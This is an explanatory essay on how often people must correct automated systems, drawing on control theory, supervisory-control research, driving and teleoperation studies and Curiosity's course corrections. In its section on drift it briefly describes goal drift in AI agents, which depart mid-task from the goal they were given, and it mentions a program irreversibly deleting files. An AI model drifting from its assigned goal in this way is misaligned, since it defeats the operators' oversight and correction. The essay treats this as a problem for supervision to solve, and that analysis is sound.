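# How often people must correct automated systems: continuous control, intermittent control and drift

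## Steering, feedback and drift

Automated systems, such as autopilots, factory controllers and AI agents (AI models that use tools in a sequence of steps to carry out a task), act for some time without a person choosing each action. When such a system moves away from what its operators want, someone has to notice and correct it. How often people must do this depends on how the system moves away and on what corrects it without human help. The basic ideas are easiest to see in a much older case, a helmsman holding a ship on a heading.

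Suppose the captain orders a heading of 090 degrees, due east. That is the reference, the state that the ship is supposed to keep to. Wind and tide push the bow around, and engineers call such pushes disturbances. When the compass reads 094 the error is four degrees, and the helmsman makes a correction by turning the ship to port. The compass then shows whether the turn was enough, and the next movement of the wheel depends on that reading. This circular arrangement, in which the result of one action becomes the input to the next, is feedback. If $r(t)$ is the reference at time $t$ and $y(t)$ the actual state, the error is

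$$e(t) = r(t) - y(t),$$

and the helmsman's job is to keep $e$ small.

Negative feedback reduces the error. A thermostat, for example, turns the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. Positive feedback increases the error, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. Even negative feedback can cause overcorrection if it arrives late. A large ship responds slowly to its rudder, and a helmsman who keeps adding rudder until the bow moves will swing well past the heading. In "open loop" control, the controller receives no information about the result while the action runs, as when a helmsman sets the rudder and then shuts his eyes.

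The American mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues coined the name "cybernetics" for the science of feedback in 1947, from the Greek word for steersman. Documenta's *cybernetics or control and communication in the animal and machine* reproduces a passage in which Wiener explained that the name also honoured James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 article on governors, the devices that regulate an engine's speed, because "governor" comes from the same Greek word through Latin. He added that ships' steering engines were among the earliest and best-developed feedback mechanisms.

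### Watching, deciding and acting

To hold a heading, someone has to monitor the compass, decide whether the error matters, and intervene by moving the wheel. Each of these steps can be continuous or intermittent, and how often one happens does not determine how often the others do.

People can monitor a system and intervene in it at different rates. In a heavy sea, a helmsman may watch the compass and move the wheel the whole time, while a control-room operator may watch the displays for an entire shift and touch nothing. On a long passage across a steady current, a helmsman can hold the rudder a few degrees over for hours and glance at the compass every few minutes. He intervenes continuously but monitors only intermittently, so he can't respond to a change in the current until he next looks. A person may also see an error immediately but wait until it reaches some size before deciding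 to correct it.

Asking whether a system is under continuous or intermittent control raises several questions. A company that claims continuous human oversight of its software might mean that a log records every action, that an employee reads the log as it grows, or that an employee can stop the software at any moment. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

### Loops inside loops

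An aircraft's autopilot compares the actual heading with a set value many times a second and moves the control surfaces to correct any difference. The pilot changes the set value occasionally, when the route bends or air traffic control asks for a turn. In a slower loop, the airline checks weather and fuel and sometimes revises the route. These loops are nested, with each slower loop setting the reference for the faster one inside it.

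Occasional human attention is enough only because the control loops are nested. A gust must be corrected almost at once, and the autopilot does that. A badly chosen waypoint may do no harm for ten minutes, which gives the pilot time to notice it. But the inner loop doesn't protect against a bad reference. If a good autopilot is given the wrong heading, it holds that heading very accurately, and its error signal stays close to zero.

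Human-factors researchers, who study how people and equipment work together, call the pilot's position supervisory control, in which a machine runs the fast loop and a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in from time to time. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) sets out the concept. The name comes from an analogy with an office supervisor, who gives staff general directives. The staff turn these into detailed actions and report back in summary. How closely the supervisor has to be involved depends on how capable the staff are.

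The strict definition of supervisory control requires the computer to close a loop of its own, sensing the results of its actions and adjusting to them. A broader definition also covers a computer that expands a command into detailed actions and carries them out open loop, without sensing the results. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the supervisor, who sees everything through the computer, may be unable to tell which kind is running. The difference affects how often the supervisor should check, because only a closed-loop computer corrects small errors between checks.

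They also describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five activities:

- planning what the machine should do;
- instructing the computer;
- monitoring its operation and making minor adjustments;
- intervening to stop a task or handle a fault;
- learning from the experience in order to plan better.

The cycle has its own nested loops. Feedback within monitoring comes at very short intervals. The loop from intervention back to new instructions takes longer, and the loop from learning back to planning takes the longest. Their "monitoring" includes small changes to a set point, but it is clearer to use the word only for observation and count every adjustment, however small, as an intervention. Overall, they describe the supervisor's behaviour as "intermittent more than continuous".

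Sheridan and Hennessy conjecture that control across more levels has wider and slower effects, and that an inappropriate action is then more likely to end in loss of control unless the lower levels interpret the command sensibly. Separating the levels is efficient in normal operation because the supervisor can ignore the detail, but it makes the system's state hard to work out during a fault. Nuclear plants of the time accordingly divided the response to faults by severity. Extreme abnormalities triggered the main safety systems electronically, and operators took the follow-up actions. Operators handled less threatening failures entirely themselves.

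How often supervisors check an automated system is weak evidence of how much checking it requires, because their checking may depend on how trustworthy the system seems to them. An operator who distrusts the machine spends extra time checking its low-level functions, however reliable it actually is. Operators can also rely on automation too much. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a 1982 result in which fairly inexperienced operators sometimes handed a task to a computer algorithm despite readily available evidence that they did it better and faster themselves.

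Supervisory control commonly takes one of two forms. In one, the machine runs by itself while a person occasionally observes it and adjusts it when that seems necessary. In the other, the machine accepts an instruction, carries it out, reports the result and waits. Both forms suit work at a distance, because the fast feedback stays at the machine and a slow radio link only delays the next instruction.

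When its supervisor is away, a machine that runs continuously keeps going, along with any error it has picked up, while one that waits for instructions stands idle, which wastes time but causes no further damage. An AI agent can work either way. A programmer might let it go through a list of software bugs overnight, or ask it to fix one bug and report back. If the agent reports after each task, the size of the task sets the interval between checks, so a very large task leaves it unsupervised for as long as the overnight run does.

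### Steering by hand is already intermittent

Research on manual control gives good reason to doubt that a person steering by hand exercises truly continuous control. In *From gunnery to homeostasis*, Loram, Gollee and colleagues recount the work of the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who studied people aiming guns at moving targets. In a 1947 paper, Craik described the human operator as a servo, a feedback device that drives an error towards zero, but one that works in separate bursts. The operator plans a movement from what he sees at that moment, executes it open loop (without adjusting it along the way), looks at the result and plans another. Craik put the rate at two to three actions a second.

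Part of Craik's evidence was that when a target jumps twice in quick succession, people respond more slowly to the second jump than to the first, as though they could not begin a new plan until they had finished the current one. Psychologists call this delay the refractory period. Craik argued that the same process underlies movement that looks smooth, because a practised operator predicts well enough for the bursts to run together. This makes the theory hard to test, because a smooth record is compatible with both bursts and continuous control if well-joined bursts look exactly like continuous control.

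Loram and colleagues avoided the problem by making continuous control impossible. Their participants balanced an unstable load, similar to an upright stick that is always about to fall, using a joystick that they could only tap gently, so the hand had no effect between taps. They managed this easily and held the load slightly better than when they kept a hand on the joystick. They settled most often at about two taps a second, close to Craik's figure. They also coped better when tapping if the experimenters changed the joystick's sensitivity without warning, possibly because a pause lets the person see what the load does by itself, and so separate a change in the system from the effects of their own last action.

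The experiment shows that this task doesn't require continuous control but, as Loram and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot show that people normally do without it. Van de Kamp, Gawthrop and colleagues provide closer evidence in *Refractoriness in Sustained Visuo-Manual Control* (2013), where they looked for the refractory period in sustained tracking. Thirteen people used a joystick to make a dot follow a jumping target on a screen. The joystick set the dot's position, velocity or acceleration, each harder to control than the one before. Interference between successive responses lasted for up to 250, 350 and 550 milliseconds respectively, whereas an unchanging continuous controller would have reacted to two successive jumps with the same delay. In the velocity and acceleration tasks, the interference appeared only when the target reversed direction. These results are evidence of intermittency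 in sustained control, but they don't support a claim as general as Craik's.

Peter Gawthrop, Ian Loram and colleagues turned Craik's idea into a mathematical model. The controller observes the system, uses an internal model to predict its behaviour, and acts open loop on that prediction. It replans when the error grows too large, but only after a minimum interval has passed since the last plan. *Intermittent control models of human standing* explains that this scheme covers a range of behaviour. If the disturbances are large and the error threshold is small, the controller replans every time the minimum interval ends. With a higher threshold, it replans only when the error exceeds it, and the evidence suggests that people work this way.

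Driving gives a more familiar test. A standard continuous model of steering has the form

$$\dot{C}(t) = K \cdot P(t - \tau_d),$$

where $\dot{C}$ is the rate at which the driver turns the wheel, $P$ the error the driver perceives, $K$ the strength of the response and $\tau_d$ the delay in perceiving, deciding and moving. Markkula, Boer and colleagues (2018), in *Sustained sensorimotor control as intermittent decisions about prediction errors*, replaced this steady response with a series of decisions. In their model, evidence of error builds up to a threshold and sets off one stepwise turn of the wheel, sized to the error. The model then subtracts the expected effect of that turn from the error perceived afterwards, so that the driver does not correct the same error twice. On data from a driving simulator, stepwise adjustments described the steering better than continuous control did, both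 in ordinary lane-keeping and in a demanding task near the limits of the car's handling.

In *Intermittent control and retinal optic flow when maintaining a curvilinear path*, Nguyen and Benderius (2025) identified 2,084 separate steering corrections in the bends over 80 simulator runs by eight drivers, about 26 a run. The count fell from 238 on the drivers' first lap to 189 on their fifth, which suggests learning. However, their method represents any steering record as a sum of short bursts, so the count alone cannot rule out continuous control.

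Whether people control continuously or intermittently is still unsettled. Some reflexes respond continuously to disturbances of ten cycles a second and more, and some researchers hold that continuous feedback dominates the control of posture. But for steering by eye and hand, the case for intermittent control is strong enough to change how steering compares with supervision. A driver who corrects twice a second leaves the car uncorrected for half a second at a time, while a supervisor who checks a plant every hour leaves it for about seven thousand times as long. Both rely on prediction in between. Half a second is safe for the driver because the car does not go far in that time and the driver knows roughly where it will go. An hour is safe for the supervisor only if the plant changes little in that time and the supervisor knows roughly how it will change.

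### Four meanings of drift

Drift is a growing departure from the reference that continues until something corrects it. A gust that pushes a boat's bow off course causes a temporary error rather than drift if the bow then swings back. But people use the word for at least four different problems, and a correction that fixes one may not fix another.

The simplest kind of drift is accumulated error in the system. A compass that drifts by a tenth of a degree an hour is off by a full degree after ten hours, and an autopilot that relies on it turns the ship by the same amount without detecting an error. Each change is too small to attract attention. Correcting the drift requires comparing the system with a reference outside the control loop, such as a landmark or a satellite fix, and then resetting it.

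The environment can also change while the system stays the same. Suppose a bank trains a model to predict which borrowers will default, and interest rates then rise. The same income and debts now carry a different risk. Specialists in machine learning call this change in the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome concept drift. Resetting the model doesn't help, because the model hasn't changed. Someone has to retrain it on newer cases or stop using it to predict defaults.

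A third possibility is that the agent's goal has changed. Let $r_s$ be the supervisor's reference and $r_m$ the one the machine is working to. A good feedback loop brings the machine's state $y$ close to $r_m$, which leaves an error of roughly $r_s - r_m$ for the supervisor, and improving the loop won't remove it. Nudging the machine back is futile because the loop corrects for the nudge as it would for any other disturbance. A helmsman who has misheard the destination will steer off again after every push on the wheel until someone repeats the order. Goal drift in AI agents, where an agent departs during a task from the goal it was given at the start, is a problem of this kind.

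Finally, the supervisor's own standard can change. A supervisor who once objected to an error of two degrees may, after months of small lapses without consequences, accept five. Either $r_s$ or the tolerance, the largest acceptable departure, has changed, whether or not the machine has too. More frequent checks do not expose this, because the supervisor applies the changed standard each time. Detecting the change requires a record of the original standard or a second person who did not experience the same months of lapses.

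## How fast a system drifts and how long it can be left

A supervisor who leaves a plant alone for an hour relies on a rough estimate of how far it can drift in that time. The most direct way to get this estimate is for operators to bring the system to its reference, stop correcting it and record the error at regular intervals. As with the drifting compass, the readings have to come from an instrument outside the control loop.

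One run is not enough to tell steady drift from random wandering, because a system that wanders at random often moves in the same direction long enough to look like it is drifting steadily. The difference becomes clear over about twenty runs. Steady drift moves the average error away from zero, while random wandering leaves the average near zero and widens the spread between runs.

Letting an airliner or a chemical reactor run uncorrected to measure its drift would be dangerous. Operators can instead use a simulator or a test rig, or stop each run when the error reaches a small fraction of the tolerance. They can also use records of normal operation to plot the error just before each correction against the time since the previous one. But operators tend to step in early when a run goes badly, so the long gaps in these records come mostly from runs that were going well, and the system looks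 safer to leave alone than it is.

### Four shapes of drift

The next step is to find a curve that fits the readings. Four simple curves cover many cases, and in each, $t$ is the time since the last correction.

With a constant bias, the error grows by the same amount every minute:

$$e(t) = bt.$$

The compass's error grows in this way.

In a random walk, the system receives many small, independent pushes in either direction. They partly cancel, so the typical error grows more slowly than the number of pushes. The standard deviation of the error, a measure of its spread over many runs, is

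$$\sigma(t) = s\sqrt{t},$$

where $s$ is the spread after one minute. The spread takes four times as long to become twice as wide.

A self-correcting system receives the same random pushes, but something pulls it back in proportion to the error, as the sides of a bowl pull back a ball that someone keeps jogging. If $k$ is the strength of the pull, then

$$\sigma(t) = s\sqrt{\frac{1-e^{-2kt}}{2k}}.$$

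At first the spread grows almost as it would in a random walk. Later the pushes and the pull balance, and the spread levels off at $s/\sqrt{2k}$.

An unstable system does the opposite, because the error feeds its own growth. The further an upright stick leans, the faster it falls. A small starting error $e_0$ becomes

$$e(t) = e_0 e^{at},$$

and it doubles every $(\ln 2)/a$ minutes.

Plotting error against time on logarithmic axes distinguishes the four cases. A constant bias gives a straight line of slope 1, and the spread of a random walk gives one of slope ½. A self-correcting system starts with slope ½ and then flattens. An unstable system curves upwards, but it becomes a straight line of slope $a$ if only the error axis is logarithmic.

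The plots matter most for an unstable system, because its early growth is easy to mistake for a constant bias. Suppose the error starts at 0.1 and grows exponentially at a rate of $a = 0.1$ per minute. In the first five minutes it rises from 0.10 to 0.16. A straight line through those readings reaches an error of 5 after more than six hours, but the true curve reaches it in 39 minutes. Anyone who stops the test early for safety therefore needs readings accurate enough to show the curvature, or an independent reason to think the growth is steady.

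### From the curve to the interval

Let $L$ be the tolerance. The longest time that the system can run uncorrected, $t_L$, is the time at which the curve reaches $L$. For the random shapes there is no certain limit, so the operator chooses a number of standard deviations, $z$, and asks when $z\sigma(t)$ reaches $L$. Solving each equation for $t$ gives:

| Shape | Longest uncorrected time $t_L$ |
|---|---|
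| Constant bias | $L/b$ |
| Random walk | $(L/zs)^2$ |
| Self-correcting | no limit if $zs/\sqrt{2k} < L$; otherwise $-\frac{1}{2k}\ln\left(1-\frac{2kL^2}{z^2s^2}\right)$ |
| Unstable | $\frac{1}{a}\ln(L/e_0)$ |

This worked example uses a tolerance of 5 units and measures time in minutes. The bias is 0.1 units a minute. The random walk has $s = 0.5$, and the operator allows for two standard deviations. The self-correcting system has the same $s$ and a weak pull of $k = 0.01$. The unstable system has $e_0 = 0.1$ and $a = 0.1$. The right-hand column shows the effect of doubling the tolerance.

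| Shape | $L = 5$ | $L = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | 50 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Random walk | 25 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Self-correcting | 35 minutes | no limit |
| Unstable | 39 minutes | 46 minutes |

Doubling the tolerance doubles the time a system can be left alone if its error comes from a constant bias, and quadruples it for a random walk. In the self-correcting system, two standard deviations never exceed about 7 units, so a tolerance of 10 removes the need for a regular check. The same tolerance gives the unstable system only seven more minutes, the time its error takes to double, and a tolerance of 20 would add another seven. Halving the starting error would also add seven minutes. Halving the growth rate would double the time to 78 minutes, so an engineer who wants to leave an unstable system alone for longer should work on the growth rate before the tolerance.

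"Two standard deviations" is also less strict than it sounds. In the random walk, the chance that the error is outside the tolerance at the 25-minute check is about 5 per cent. The chance that it has been outside at some point in the interval is about 9 per cent, because it may have come back before the check. If a brief excursion does harm, the operator has to plan for the larger figure. "No limit" in the table means only that waiting longer stops making the typical error worse. A large excursion remains possible, and the system may change and lose the pull that made it safe.

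Real systems often combine the shapes. If the same system has both the bias and the random walk of the example, the condition becomes $bt + zs\sqrt{t} = L$, and the tolerance runs out after about 13 minutes, sooner than with either alone. The random part is larger for the first 100 minutes, because a square root rises steeply near zero, and the bias is larger after that. A short test would therefore show mostly the random part, and a forecast for several hours ahead would depend on a bias that the test hardly measured.

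### Allowing for delay

The person who checks has to look some time before the error reaches the tolerance. Reading the instruments, deciding and acting all take time, and the system then takes time to respond. If the whole delay is $d$, the checking interval $T$ can be at most

$$T = t_L - d.$$

With a delay of ten minutes and a tolerance of 5, the limits in the example fall to 40 minutes for the bias, 15 for the random walk and 29 for the unstable system. If $d$ is longer than $t_L$, no schedule of human checks can keep the system within tolerance, and a faster automatic loop must do so.

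Delay also affects how large the correction should be. In the unstable system, a supervisor who checks the system after 29 minutes sees an error of about 1.8. By the time the correction arrives ten minutes later, the error is 5. Subtracting 1.8 leaves 3.2, which grows back to 5 in less than five minutes, before another correction could arrive. The supervisor has to subtract the error expected when the correction arrives, which requires a good estimate of $a$. With a constant bias, subtracting only the observed error leaves an error of just 1.

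### Two limits on unstable systems

Control theorists have worked out how much information is needed to control an unstable system. They usually count time in steps and describe the system by $\lambda$, the factor by which its error grows at each step. The unstable system in the example has a $\lambda$ of about 1.1 if a step lasts one minute.

The data-rate theorem concerns the amount of information that the controller receives. Suppose the controller knows only that the error lies somewhere in a range of width $W$. One step later the range has stretched to $\lambda W$. A message of $R$ bits can distinguish $2^R$ cases, so it can tell the controller which of $2^R$ equal slices of the range contains the error. The controller then shifts the system to bring the middle of that slice to zero. The remaining range has width $\lambda W/2^R$, which is smaller than $W$ only if

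$$R > \log_2 \lambda.$$

If several parts of the system are unstable, the data rate the controller needs is the sum of the logarithms of their growth factors. Stable parts add nothing because their errors die away on their own. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits a general version of the theorem to Tatikonda and Mitter and a version for systems with random noise to Nair and Evans.

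*Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) points out that the critical rate depends only on the growth factors, not on the tolerance. In the example, the controller needs one bit for each doubling of the error, or about one every seven minutes, whether the tolerance is 5 or 5,000. Someone who reads a dial to one part in a hundred learns between six and seven bits, enough in principle for six steps of a system that doubles at every step. A yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit, so the same system would need a new answer at every step.

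The theorem gives the least information that keeps the error from growing forever, but a controller near that minimum performs badly. If new disturbances widen the range by $w$ at each step, the range settles at $w/(1-\lambda/2^R)$ with $R$ bits per step. For $\lambda = 1.5$, that is $4w$ with one bit and $1.6w$ with two. As $R$ falls towards the minimum, the range grows without bound.

*The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that if the channel always carries some risk of a message being misread, very large errors become rarer only as a power of their size, however clever the controller is. This makes them much more common than they would be under a bell curve. The basic theorem also assumes a linear system with a known growth factor. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) gives a strategy that can stabilise a system with unpredictable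 growth over a channel of limited rate, but it has to change over time.

The other limit concerns observations that sometimes fail to arrive. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues studied it in 2004 for the Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating a system's state from noisy measurements. Suppose each observation arrives with probability $p$, independently of the others. Each missed observation multiplies the error by $\lambda$ and the squared error by $\lambda^2$. A run of $n$ misses has probability $(1-p)^n$ and multiplies the squared error by $\lambda^{2n}$. The average over all possible runs stays finite only if $(1-p)\lambda^2$ is less than 1, so the observations must arrive with a probability of more than

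$$p_c = 1 - \frac{1}{\lambda^2}.$$

*Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010) states that some such critical value exists for every unstable system that meets a few standard conditions, although the formula is this simple only in special cases such as a system with a single variable. The two limits rise together as the growth factor increases:

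| Growth factor per step $\lambda$ | Least information per step | Least share of observations that must arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.14 bits | 17% |
| 1.5 | 0.58 bits | 56% |
| 2 | 1 bit | 75% |

*Intermittent Kalman Filtering* (2013) describes the critical value as a sharp threshold. The average squared error stays bounded if and only if the probability of loss is below it.

An average number of checks per day can therefore be misleading. Take a system with $\lambda = 1.5$ and an accurate check at every second step. Its error grows by a factor of 2.25 between checks but stays bounded because the supervisor removes it each time. If each step instead has a 50 per cent chance of a check, the supervisor makes just as many checks on average, but the expected squared error grows without limit, because keeping it bounded takes a chance of about 56 per cent or more. The damage comes from long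 gaps, which are rare enough that the system would look normal on most days. With $\lambda = 2$ and the same 50 per cent chance, a given run of five steps has no check only about 3 per cent of the time, but the error then multiplies by 32.

The formula also assumes that missing one observation doesn't make missing the next more likely. But a supervisor who falls ill or loses a network connection misses many in a row, so a plan based on the formula may underestimate the long gaps.

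### Driving without looking

In the 1960s, the American psychologist John Senders measured how long drivers on a real road could go without seeing it. He sandblasted the visor of a motorcycle helmet so that it let in light but no detail, as he recalled in Improbable Research's *Interview with Distracted-Driving Pioneer Senders* (2011). A timer raised the visor for a quarter of a second, half a second or longer and then let it drop.

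*The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving* (Senders, Kristofferson and colleagues, 1967) assumes that drivers attend to the road only intermittently. Between looks, a driver becomes less certain of the car's position and of what else may be on the road, and looks again when the uncertainty passes a threshold. The researchers tested this in four experiments, on an interstate highway and on a racetrack, controlling either the car's speed or the length of the intervals when the driver could not see the road. At higher speeds drivers could tolerate only shorter intervals, and tighter bends also affected how long they could go without seeing the road. Half a second of sight between intervals was enough for an experienced driver to keep control. The researchers called their model a "fair approximation" of what drivers did.

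The interval also seems better measured in metres than in seconds. Kujala, Mäkelä and colleagues (2016), in *The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving Revisited*, recalculated the figures for one driver on the interstate and found that he covered about 30 metres blind at any speed, which takes 1.8 seconds at 60 kilometres an hour and 1.1 seconds at 100. A constant distance is plausible because a car that points one degree away from the direction of its lane moves sideways by about half a metre in 30 metres of travel, however fast it goes. This is a constant bias, with $b$ fixed per metre travelled but rising with speed when measured per second.

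Kujala and colleagues proposed that uncertainty grows with the number of relevant events that a driver has to keep track of, such as junctions, signs and other cars. If $D$ is the number of events per metre and $U_{max}$ the uncertainty that the driver will accept, the blind distance is

$$OD = \frac{U_{max}}{D}.$$

In a simulator study, 97 drivers chose both their speed and when to look at the road. The distance they drove without looking varied systematically with the demands of the road, while the time they went without looking changed much less. The drivers seem to have adjusted their speed to suit the road and kept looking at roughly the same rate. The interval between checks on an automated system may also be best measured in parts made or transactions processed, rather than in time.

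Other experiments support the link between uncertainty and looking. In *Attentional Demand as a Measure of the Influence of Visibility Conditions*, six drivers wearing darkened goggles drove a slalom course at 30 or 45 miles an hour. They pressed a foot switch whenever they wanted a half-second look. They looked more often when the goggles were darker, and this effect was stronger at the higher speed.

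All these drivers chose when to look, so the results show how much uncertainty they would accept, which may differ from what was safe. Kujala and colleagues found consistent differences between individuals. Experience was not a major influence on the blind distance a driver chose, but experienced drivers kept to their lane better over similar distances. A safe interval has to be worked out from the errors drivers make. In a thesis that tested nine drivers in a simulator, Crameri found that longer blind intervals led to more driving errors, particularly beyond three seconds. Unpredictable interruptions made the drivers slow down but did not increase their errors.

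### Four corrections on the way to Mars

A spacecraft can go much longer without correction because its path is so predictable. NASA's Curiosity rover travelled 567 million kilometres to Mars in 254 days, and engineers corrected its course four times. Wong, Kangas and colleagues, in *Mars Science Laboratory Propulsive Maneuver Design and Execution*, give the details:

| Date in 2012 | Time left before arrival | Change in velocity |
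|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 208 days | 5.5 metres per second |
| 26 March | 133 days | 0.71 metres per second |
| 26 June | 40 days | 0.041 metres per second |
| 28 July | 8 days | 0.011 metres per second |

Most of the change made by the first two corrections was planned, rather than a response to drift. The rocket's upper stage had not gone through the same cleaning as the spacecraft, so the engineers aimed the launch away from Mars to keep the stage, and any microbes on it, from hitting the planet, according to NASA JPL's *Mars Science Laboratory Mission Status Report*. They also planned the January correction to leave the path well clear of Mars, in case the spacecraft failed on the way. In January they expected the next correction to shift the aim point by about 4,900 kilometres, and the March correction shifted it by about 5,000. The June correction also accounted for a change in the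 reference, because the supervisors had decided to move the landing site by a few kilometres.

Between corrections, a small error in velocity makes the error in position grow steadily. The last correction changed the spacecraft's velocity by 0.011 metres per second. Over eight days, that moves a spacecraft by about 7.6 kilometres, which is very close to the shift in the aim point that the engineers calculated. The shallow angle at which the spacecraft would enter the atmosphere magnified the effect on the ground, so without the correction Curiosity would have missed its landing target by about 39 kilometres.

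The same correction takes a larger change in velocity if it is made later, because the new velocity has less time to act. Moving the aim point by 7.6 kilometres would have taken four times the change in velocity with two days left, and more than twenty times with nine hours left. But correcting very early gives any error in the correction more time to grow. In January the thrusters delivered about 2.3 per cent more than planned, an excess of 0.13 metres per second. Ignoring gravity, this alone would have added up to about 2,300 kilometres by the time of arrival. Each correction therefore left an error for the next one to remove, and these errors shrank because the corrections became smaller.

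Corrections stop being worthwhile when they are too small compared with the error they might add. For planning, the engineers assumed that any burn, however small, might be off by up to four millimetres per second. The last correction they made was only about three times that size. The team had scheduled another for two days before arrival, with backup opportunities after it, but had already decided to skip it if the best estimate of the aim point lay inside a small box around the target. The estimate was inside, so the team made no more corrections. The box didn't have to be smaller because the landing system could steer through the atmosphere and remove small errors itself. Curiosity entered the atmosphere within 0.013 degrees of the planned angle, against a permitted error of 0.2 degrees.

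The engineers kept measuring the path throughout. After the July correction, the head of the navigation team told reporters that the antennas of NASA's Deep Space Network would keep tracking the spacecraft to make sure it stayed on course, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NASA's Curiosity rover completes crucial course correction en route to Mars*. Each correction had to allow for delay, because the team stopped taking in new tracking data seven days before each of the first three burns and 13 hours before the last. There was also an emergency opportunity nine hours before arrival. The team would have stopped taking in data five hours before that, so the position used for the correction would have been 14 hours old when the spacecraft reached Mars.

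Four corrections were enough for Curiosity's eight-month journey, but another journey of that length might need more. Curiosity's team had an excellent model of the forces on the spacecraft, a launch far more accurate than required, and enough fuel to correct a much larger error. NASA JPL's *InSight Steers Toward Mars* describes a similar plan for a later lander, with at most six corrections. For both spacecraft, nearly everything that affected the path between corrections was predictable.

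### Moving and waiting

A person who controls a distant robot arm sees the result of each movement late. For an arm on the Moon, the round trip through a relay satellite takes five to six seconds. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) had people use a remote manipulator with this kind of delay and found that most of them adopted the same strategy without being told to. They made a movement, waited to see its result and then made another, which Ferrell called "move-and-wait".

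The manipulator in the earlier test was very simple, so Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with an arm that could follow the natural movements of a human hand. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg, 360 times in all, while watching the arm on television. In half the trials, a tape running between two video recorders delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds.

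All of Black's students moved and waited, although none of them knew about the earlier studies. At first their movements were too large, but they learned to judge them. They covered open space in a few big moves and saved the small, careful ones for the final alignment. The tasks took about ten times as long as they did without the delay. Each wait added slightly more than the delay itself, so the total was roughly

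$$T_{delayed} \approx T_0 + nd,$$

where $T_0$ is the time for the task without delay and $n$ the number of waits. A five-second task with twelve waits of 3.5 seconds would take about 47 seconds. Precise work suffered most because it needed more looks. Without the delay, the students could find the right position for the peg by moving it quickly to and fro until it looked right. With the delay that was impossible.

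People's tendency to use this strategy is strong enough to interfere with other research. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study connected with remote surgery, people guided a robot arm along a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. They began to move and pause in the early trials, so the researchers had to set a pace and a time limit to prevent the pauses.

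Moving and waiting works because a block stays where it is while the operator waits. The error hardly grows between movements, so a long delay slows the work without making it less accurate. An upright stick, by contrast, would fall during the pause. Black's students had a mild version of this problem because they had to hold the control still for 3.5 seconds, and breathing alone could shift it enough to spoil a precise alignment. Fatigue made this worse, and a longer delay would have meant a longer hold.

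A car also keeps moving during pauses in control. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) therefore added a form of this strategy to a remote driver's actions to stabilise a vehicle that delay would otherwise make hard to control. Their approach still depends on a good estimate of what the vehicle does during the pauses.

### Errors that are hard to measure or remove

All these calculations assume that someone can measure the error on a scale and compare it with the tolerance, and that each correction removes all or nearly all of the error. Even a small remainder shortens the time the system can be left. If the bias is constant and each correction leaves a fraction $c$ of the error, the remainder builds up to a fixed level and the longest interval falls from $L/b$ to $(1-c)L/b$. If a fifth of the error remains each time, an interval of 50 minutes falls to 40.

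In an unstable system, the leftover grows back. It multiplies by $e^{aT}$ before the next correction, so the error stays under control only if $ce^{aT}$ is less than 1, or

$$T < \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{1}{c}.$$

If $a = 0.1$ and each correction leaves a fifth of the error, the limit on the time between corrections is 16 minutes. A larger tolerance doesn't extend this limit, because at longer intervals the peak error keeps rising from one correction to the next and eventually exceeds any tolerance.

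Requiring a measurable error is more restrictive than it may appear. A navigation team can state a miss in kilometres, but an editor would struggle to put a number on how far a report has strayed from its brief. Without a scale there is no curve to fit, and the supervisor can only count failures and see whether they become more common as the interval gets longer. Experiments on AI agents are needed to show how well they fit these models.

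Some errors cannot be undone, even when they are easy to measure. If a program deletes the only copy of a file, the supervisor may notice within seconds but be unable to restore it. More frequent checks limit how many files the program can delete, but only a check before each deletion can save the first one.

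## Correcting on a schedule or when an alarm is raised

Curiosity's engineers planned the dates of their course corrections, but they skipped the fifth because the spacecraft was already close enough to its target. They were combining scheduled correction, which happens at set times, with event-triggered correction, which happens when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. A thermostat is event-triggered because it switches on the heater when the temperature drops below a set level.

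Correcting a system only when an alarm is raised avoids spending effort on it while it is still close to its reference. How much effort this saves depends on the kind of drift, and can be calculated exactly for a random walk.

### A threefold gain for a random walk

*Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) compares the two methods on a system whose error wanders at random. The variance of the error (the square of its standard deviation) grows by one unit a minute, and each correction instantly resets the error to zero. For a fair comparison, both methods make one correction every $h$ minutes on average.

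On a schedule, the variance rises in a straight line from zero just after one correction to $h$ just before the next. Its average over the interval is halfway up:

$$\frac{1}{h}\int_0^h t\,dt = \frac{h}{2}.$$

With a trigger, the correction comes when the error reaches $d$ in either direction, so the first step is to find how long that takes. Picture the error as a walker who tosses a coin every minute and moves one step left or right. From position $x$, the square of the walker's distance from zero becomes either $x^2+2x+1$ or $x^2-2x+1$, and the average of these is $x^2+1$. The squared distance therefore grows by one a minute on average, wherever the walker is. At the moment of correction it equals $d^2$, so the average walk lasts $d^2$ minutes, and

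$$h = d^2.$$

The next step is to find how large the error is between corrections. Picture thousands of walkers at once. Each one who reaches $d$ or $-d$ goes straight back to zero, so a steady stream of walkers moves outwards from the centre. Random steps produce a net movement only from a more crowded place to a less crowded one, in proportion to the difference. Since the stream is equally strong all the way from zero to $d$, the crowding must fall at a constant rate. The probability of finding the error at $x$ therefore forms a triangle, with its peak at zero and nothing at either threshold:

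$$f(x) = \frac{d-|x|}{d^2}.$$

The variance is the average of $x^2$ over this triangle:

$$2\int_0^d x^2\,\frac{d-x}{d^2}\,dx = \frac{d^2}{6} = \frac{h}{6}.$$

This is a third of the $h/2$ for correcting on a schedule. Åström and Bernhardsson also give a larger ratio, 4.7, but in that comparison the scheduled controller applies a constant push throughout each interval instead of resetting the error at once. Most of the improvement comes from the timing of the corrections.

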